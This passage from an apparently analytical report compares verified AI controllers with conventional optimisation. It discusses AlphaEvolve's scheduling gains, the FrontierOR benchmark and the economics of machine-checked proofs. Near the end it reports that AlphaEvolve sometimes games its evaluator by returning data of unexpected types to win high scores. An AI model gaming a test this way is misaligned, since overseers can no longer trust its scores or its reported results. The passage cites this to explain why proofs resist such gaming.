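All these comparisons use today's alternatives, but AI is making those alternatives better. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), in which a group of language models improves an algorithm by editing its code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system builds on the most promising ones.

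Google used it on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 8 GB free, and an emptier one has 4 cores and 16 GB free. A common rule, best fit, picks the fuller machine, which leaves 2 cores with no memory that no other job can use. The emptier machine would still have room for a second job of the same size.

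AlphaEvolve found a simple scoring rule for such choices. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. For a company that spent $30 billion a year on computing, 0.7% would be worth $210 million a year, which is about what Dalrymple wanted from a whole domain.

AI designed this rule, but it runs as ordinary code with no neural network making the decisions, so this report counts it as an improvement to the conventional alternative. Google DeepMind says the code is easier to understand, debug and predict. A scheduler can also check that a machine has enough memory before placing a job there, so a proof would add little.

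Others can do the same. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) used a similar method to evolve a virtual machine scheduler, drawing on records from Huawei's cloud service, with best fit as the baseline. The search took 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or roughly seven to ten hours. Google has offered AlphaEvolve for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

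Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports results closer to infrastructure. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% over a heavily optimised earlier solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year, or about £22,500 at an assumed £1.50 per kilometre. That saving can justify a programme that costs little to run, but not a proof costing £0.4 million a year.

AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that solves the full alternating-current equations for a power grid. The network had found workable solutions to 14% of problems, and the improved version found them for over 88%. An operator could check each solution against the equations and use a conventional solver when a solution fails, again without needing a proof about the network.

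### AI that writes optimisation models

Conventional optimisation has needed experts to turn a business problem into equations. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write industrial mixed-integer programming models, add new business rules to them and predict which variables the solver can ignore. This reduces the expert labour required, and so lowers the cost of conventional optimisation, the main alternative to verified AI.

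AI still does poorly on the hardest optimisation problems. *FrontierOR* (2026) gave 12 language models 180 problems from the research literature, described in words. Each model had to write a complete program, which then ran on large cases the model had not seen. A program succeeded if its answer met every constraint, was at most 1% worse than the commercial solver Gurobi's, and took no longer to compute. The best model succeeded on 39% of cases.

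On the 50 hardest problems in *FrontierOR*, the best model succeeded on 51% of cases at its first attempt, and an evolutionary method similar to AlphaEvolve's raised this to 78%. The first-attempt score may be higher on hard problems because Gurobi also performs poorly on them. Gurobi, limited to one processor core and one hour, failed to prove its answer optimal in 52% of the benchmark's large cases, and the median remaining gap in those cases was 24.3%. A gap that large might leave much more room for a better algorithm than MISO's gaps of 0.11% to 0.28%, which left almost none.

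An operator can use an AI-written program at little risk by running it alongside Gurobi, discarding any plan that breaks a constraint, and choosing the cheapest plan left. This works even if the AI succeeds only 39% of the time, and newer models will probably do better.

However, the check is only as good as its list of constraints. For the hot-water tank, a model that left out the upper limit of 65 °C would still find the 30-pence plan, because the limit had no effect that day. On another day, its plan could overheat the water.

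### Whether AI helps proofs more than it helps their rivals

AI now writes long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, which should reduce K. ARIA's interview with Dalrymple gives a reason to expect proofs to benefit more from AI than other methods do. AI systems often learn to score well on a test without doing what its designers wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes produces programs that return data of an unexpected type, which tricks the evaluator into giving a high score. A proof checker is much harder to trick because it accepts a program only if the proof covers every case.

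This advantage matters more as AI-written code becomes too long for people to review. But the same tools could also prove that a robust MPC controller, a safety filter or a scheduling rule like AlphaEvolve's is correct. Simple code is easier to verify than a neural network, so proofs that take little effort to produce could strengthen the guarantees available from conventional software.

Better models are even more widely useful, because a MIP solver can use one at once, without waiting for a controller and a proof.

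In the plant example, cheaper proofs can save at most the £0.4 million that assurance costs now. If AI cut that cost to £0.1 million and nothing else changed, verified AI would go from £0.2 million more expensive than the unverified controller to £0.1 million cheaper at e = 2%. But if AI-assisted testing also halved the unverified controller's accident risk, that controller's total would fall by £0.75 million, making it £0.65 million cheaper than verified AI. Under a ban, the same cut in assurance costs would double the added value to £0.6 million, unless AI also improved MPC. A 0.7% improvement on MPC's £94 million, the percentage AlphaEvolve achieved at Google, would be worth £0.66 million and would cancel the gain.

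Cheap proofs would make more difference where nobody can afford them today. A manufacturer of thermostats or household batteries could verify the controller in each model it sells, and a small plant could get a proof for each new version of its controller. The savings at each site would be small, but there are many such sites.

Errors in the model ultimately limit the incentive to adopt verified controllers. Even if proofs were free, the plant's operator would prefer the verified controller to the unverified one only if the chance of a wrong model were below 3.3%, and would prefer it to MPC only if that chance were below 6.7%. Ammann similarly argues, in a thesis for Dalrymple's former programme, that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. AI can help by proposing edge cases and pointing out hidden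 assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the sensor in the pipe is accurate.
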